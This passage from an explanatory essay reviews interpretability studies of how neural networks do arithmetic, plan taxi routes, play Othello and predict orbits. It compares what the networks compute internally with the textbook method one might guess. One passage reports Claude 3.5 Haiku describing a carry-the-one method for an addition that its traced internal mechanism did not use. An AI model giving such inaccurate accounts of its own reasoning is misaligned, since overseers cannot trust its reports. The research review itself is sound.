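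They plotted the activity of these neurons against the two numbers in the question. One neuron was active in subtractions with answers between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more probable. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. Rules this crude can still give an exact answer if there are enough of them. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours those from 140 to 160, and a third favours those ending in 8. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three.

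Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind. When they switched off the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on questions that fit the pattern, and by less on other questions. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a memorized table or a robust algorithm.

Llama 3's mistakes weakly support this account. Questions it got wrong matched more of the rules, on average, than questions it got right, but the rules gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The researchers also traced the rules back through Pythia's training. The rules accumulated gradually, and they already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. The researchers saw no sign of one mechanism replacing another, as happens in grokking.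 They chose the categories of rule by looking at the plots, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognize. They also caution that models that split numbers into single digits may work differently.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) gives a more unified account of GPT-J, Pythia and Llama 3.1. It reports that they represent a number as a point on a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. Height corresponds to the number's size, and the direction one faces corresponds to its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. The full representation combines several cycles of different lengths. The paper proposes that the models add by rotating, much as Neel Nanda's small network does. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 use that helix to produce the answer. In some layers, a helix for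 a + b with nine parameters fitted the activations better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions.

This is good evidence that the models track the sum, which supports the third conclusion. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, that they run one particular algorithm, because finding the helix for a + b doesn't show how the earlier layers combined a and b. The two accounts may also describe the same mechanism at different scales. A neuron that responds to height along the helix would be active for a range of answers, and one that responds to the angle around it would be active for even numbers or for a particular last digit. Nikankin and colleagues similarly regard the cycles found in earlier work as part of a more complicated mechanism.

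Researchers at Anthropic reported a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They traced which internal features influenced which others as the model added 36 and 59, and tested the result by suppressing some of those features. One path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out that it ends in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines which one is correct. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the school method of carrying the one, which did not match the mechanism they had traced. The correct answer did not reveal that mechanism either.

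### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A harder behavioural test can sometimes substitute for inspecting a model's internals. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a simple game to explain why legal moves are weak evidence that a model tracks the board. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

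Researchers trained transformers on directions for taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" and "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, the networks produced possible routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time.

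The size of these networks doesn't rule out a lookup table that gives the best next turn for each pair of current location and destination. There are about 21 million such pairs, so the table would take about 63 million bits, and the smallest network, with 89 million weights, could hold five times that much. To find the right entry, the network would still have to compute the current location from the turns so far.

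Vafa and colleagues based two tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. A network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses two different situations and checks which continuations the network accepts in one but not the other. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that it identifies.

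| Training routes | Valid next turns | Current intersection read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The 100% figure for valid turns is rounded up, since no network was perfect. The compression test is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and counted a failure if the network gave any turn in them a probability below 1% after the other route. If each continuation had 50 turns and disagreements were independent, one disagreement in about 2,200 turns would lower the score to 0.5.

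Vafa and colleagues tested whether the random-walk network's score could reflect a good map with occasional errors. They drew the map implied by its routes, adding a street that doesn't exist only when a route required one. The result had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

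The researchers tested how the networks handled detours by replacing some of their turns with the valid turn that the network ranked lowest. When they replaced 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. Although its map was wrong in places, the random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when they replaced half its turns.

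On the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and the one trained on championship games scored 0.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each network's own, the random-game network completed 97% of games legally and the championship network completed 5%. Li and colleagues' probe recovered the contents of more than 90% of the squares from the championship network, so a probe can be fairly accurate even when a network's moves don't depend consistently on the board.

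GPT-4 had similar trouble with a puzzle about seating three people. It found the right arrangement whenever the clues allowed only one. But its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often answered that a further clue was possible after one set and impossible after the other.

### Orbits with and without forces

Newton's laws explain Kepler's ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits accurately also calculates this force. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems.

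To find out what the network had learned, they retrained it briefly on new tasks and observed how it generalized from a few examples. They call this method an inductive bias probe, though it doesn't read activations. In each task, the correct output depended only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. If the network had organized orbits by these variables, it should have given similar answers for orbits in similar states. Its answers for such orbits often differed widely, and it gave similar answers for orbits in very different states.

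They also trained it to predict the force itself. After learning from 1% of the forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 systems and used a program to search for formulas that summarize its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For five groups of systems, the program found five different formulas, including cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that had access to the true variables. The network's predictions therefore follow no single law of gravity. It may not contain five laws either, since the program will find a formula to fit almost any set of errors.

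Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two tokens. Even after training, a linear probe of the tokens recovered only 86% of the variation in position, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network with such a poor record of position can't accurately calculate the distances it needs to work out forces.

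Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to the past positions so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions the network could see. The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a linear probe could recover.

| Past positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
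| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Newton's method needs only two positions, which together give the planet's location and velocity. With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. The networks that were given more positions predicted better, because fitting a long curve averages out the noise, but they contained less accurate information about force. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations.

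This is one of the clearest cases of similar behaviour with different internal variables, although the evidence comes from probes alone. In these simulations the position determines the force, and two positions determine the whole ellipse. All the information was therefore available to both kinds of network, and the probes show only which quantities were easy to read from each. Nobody has yet altered a network's internal representation of the force to see whether the planet's predicted path changes.

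Vafa's team also applied their retraining test to Othello, using networks they had trained themselves. They gave each board an arbitrary label, retrained a network on a few examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 and one with no previous training scored 0.708. This may be because a network can organize its activations around what it needs for the next move, which gives it little advantage on a task that needs the rest of the board. In another experiment, the researchers retrained networks to report the whole board, and the reported board often had wrong squares but exactly the right legal moves. Networks that scored better on the retraining test were also better at learning tasks that need the rest of the board, such as judging which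 player has more discs.

### The same output from different internals

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce badly organized networks even when the output is right. They call a representation fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of information in separate pieces, and entangled if pieces that should be independent interfere with one another. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, some from an open-ended evolutionary search and others trained to draw the same pictures in the usual way, by adjusting the weights in small steps. The outputs matched, but the internal parts of the evolved networks corresponded much more neatly to parts of the picture.

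Suppose an adding machine has ten separate copies of the child's table of 200 digit cases, one for each column. It gives the same answer as the child to every sum of two ten-digit numbers. But if a digit changes its meaning, the child corrects one table, while the machine, like the speaker in Evans's example who knows a language as a list of sentences, needs ten corrections. Size doesn't help to tell them apart, because even ten tables of 1,000 bits are tiny compared with any language model. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) hypothesizes that two representations can be equivalent in everything we observe and still disagree when we intervene.

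Networks that draw one picture are very different from language models, so it is unclear how far the hypothesis extends. The arithmetic results give it some support. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation, even though addition and subtraction have a lot in common.

### How often the obvious guess was right

The table compares what closer study found in each network with what someone might have guessed from its ordinary test scores alone, namely that it used the textbook model of its subject. The last column gives the strongest of the four conclusions that the evidence supports.

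| Network | Obvious guess | Result | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Tracks the board | Right | Tracks variables |
| Othello, championship games | Tracks the board | Partly right | Reuses computation |
| Llama 3 and similar models, arithmetic | Uses the school method | Wrong | Tracks variables, some of them coarse |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, addition | Uses the school method | Wrong | Tracks variables |
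| Taxis, shortest routes (both networks) | Has a street map | Wrong | Reuses computation |
| Taxis, random walks | Has a street map | Partly right | Reuses computation, perhaps tracks location |
| Orbits, coordinates in bins | Calculates forces | Wrong | Reuses computation |
| Orbits, 100 past positions | Calculates forces | Wrong | Tracks variables (probes only) |
| Orbits, 2 past positions | Calculates forces | Right | Tracks variables (probes only) |

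The guess was right in two of the nine cases and partly right in two more. The more cautious guess, that the network reuses computation, was right in all nine. None of the cases establishes the fourth conclusion, and the best support for it comes from the small network that Nanda's team reverse-engineered. In the belief-state experiments, a theory of what a good predictor must distinguish led to a better guess than the textbook model would have, and probes found the states that the theory predicted.

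Nine cases are too few for a reliable success rate, and researchers are more likely to write about a network that does something surprising. The cases also provide little evidence about the strongest current models. Developers rarely publish those models' weights, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments on them, and Liu and colleagues' 2026 study used small transformers trained only on simulated orbits.

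The guess held better for the networks trained on random games and random walks than for those trained on expert play and shortest routes. Random moves lead to odd positions where a shortcut is likely to fail, and experts and taxi drivers rarely get into such positions. But the random datasets were also much larger, with 20 million games compared with about 140,000, and 4.7 billion tokens of directions compared with 120 million for the shortest routes. We can't tell from these experiments whether the variety or the amount of data made the difference.
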